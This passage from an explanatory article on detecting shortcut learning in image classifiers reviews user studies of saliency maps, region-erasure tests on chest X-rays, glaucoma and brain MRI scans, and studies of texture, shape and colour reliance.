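Testing the network by erasing the tag should avoid most of these false alarms. The criterion for reliance is based on the effect of adding a tag, and removing that tag restores the original image and its prediction. In the normal network, removal would therefore change the prediction in fewer than 10% of images. But a tester can only remove the tag if she suspects it or if a search finds it in a tagged image, because a map of an untagged image can't highlight it.

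### Do people notice?

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Everyone saw the network's predictions along with gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients maps. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients maps, it was 3 for both networks. Most people noticed that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

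Adebayo and colleagues followed this up in 2022 with a study of 200 people and told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction, and TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the tester defined.

| People received | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
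|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the possible shortcuts and had TCAV results rejected the network. SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious, but their median rating of 3 was neutral. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* therefore gives good reason to doubt that looking at maps is enough. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still be effective for unknown shortcuts and proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation.

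Neither group of participants used an erasure method, so the studies do not show whether people would do better with one. An advantage of a learned mask is that people can test it by erasing the highlighted tag and watching the prediction, but they would still have to recognise the tag as a problem.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

In medicine, a tester often knows where the evidence should be and can erase that region without searching for a mask. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset. They trained networks to detect five conditions from full images, from images without the lungs and from images with only the lungs. They marked the lung region with the lungs' outline in some versions and with a box around the lungs in others. The box matters because an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, lies outside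 the lungs but mostly within the box.

They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Networks trained and tested with the whole box missing still reached at least 0.74 on every condition. The 0.74 was for pneumonia, where a simple model using only birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60.

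Retraining shows that the rest of the image contains clues, but it doesn't show that a network trained on full images uses them. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested the full-image networks on images with regions erased. For all five conditions, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. Part of that gap may arise because lungs cut out along their outline look unfamiliar to the networks, since performance rose considerably when the image showed the whole box around them. But unfamiliarity cannot easily explain why a network still detects disease when the lungs are erased. Together with the retraining results, this is strong evidence that the networks rely on something outside the lungs.

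The same procedure gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc. The AUC was 0.68 with full photographs of the eye and 0.44 with a box-shaped area containing the disc removed. With the disc alone, the AUC was 0.78 when the disc was cut out along its outline but 0.64 when it was cut out as a box, so the outline may have given the network useful information about the disc's shape.

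Erasing the lungs does not show which clue a network uses. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, one possible clue is the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. Other researchers found the same pattern in a second dataset. These comparisons involve different patients, and the collapsed lungs may have been easier to see in one group than in the other. Comparing the same images before and after erasing the drain would remove that difference.

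A tester can also add something to an input instead of erasing part of it. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add one disease to X-rays that showed no abnormalities. In every network tested, this also changed the predictions for other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for a hernia. Some diseases occur together, so a changed prediction is not always a mistake, but a link between these two is hard to justify medically.

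For models that answer questions about medical images, the simplest erasure removes the entire image. *PathoJev* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters answered 95.1% of PathVQA's pathology questions correctly with the images and 86.2% without them. A 9-billion-parameter version fell from 94.6% to 62.1%. The larger model's high score with images is therefore weak evidence that it can read them. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) addresses this problem by also scoring models on only the 1,976 of its 2,548 cases that require the image.

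### Where, but not what

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, erased texture from brain scans instead of erasing a region. They used 990 scans from people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. Researchers often use software to remove the skull from such scans before training a network. Tinauer and colleagues trained networks on scans with and without the skull. They also trained networks on versions with every point turned black or white according to a brightness threshold, which destroys the texture of grey and white matter but keeps much of the brain's shape.

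| Scans | Original brightness | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With skull | 71.1% | About 62.5% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 81.6% |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by about 10 points, and then removing the texture lowered it little or not at all. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks barely used texture and relied largely on the brain's outline, which skull removal had made sharper. As in the chest X-ray study, retraining alone shows only that texture was unnecessary. The attribution maps from the black-and-white skull-stripped scans had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those from the original skull-stripped scans, which moderately supports the conclusion that the networks barely used texture.

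It is less clear whether this is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline contains real medical evidence as well as any traces of the skull-removal software. The high threshold also gave 78.0% with the skull still in the scan, so much of the gain did not require skull removal. Processing the same scans with different skull-removal software would help show whether the networks rely on signs of the disease or traces of the software.

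An ordinary mask could not have separated texture from outline in this way, because it has one value for each location and so erases the colour, texture and shape there together. One network might recognise a school bus by its yellow paint, another by the pattern of its windows and a third by its boxy outline. Covering the bus would flip all three predictions, and the same mask could explain each of them. To distinguish the networks, a tester has to change one property and leave the others in place, as Wagner and colleagues did when they swapped colour channels.

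Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images on texture. However, suppressing one property without affecting the others is difficult. Blurring a photograph to remove texture also softens the edges that define small shapes, and a brightness threshold can move the outline it is meant to preserve.

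The blurred background that Adebayo and colleagues planted is an extreme case because the shortcut is a lack of fine detail. All four of their gradient methods struggled to reveal it. A deletion test that replaces regions with blur would probably miss it too, since blurring a blurred background changes almost nothing. Replacing the background with grey might change the prediction but would not show whether the network had relied on the blur or on the scene itself. Blurring the backgrounds of pictures from other classes would directly test whether the network relies on the blur.
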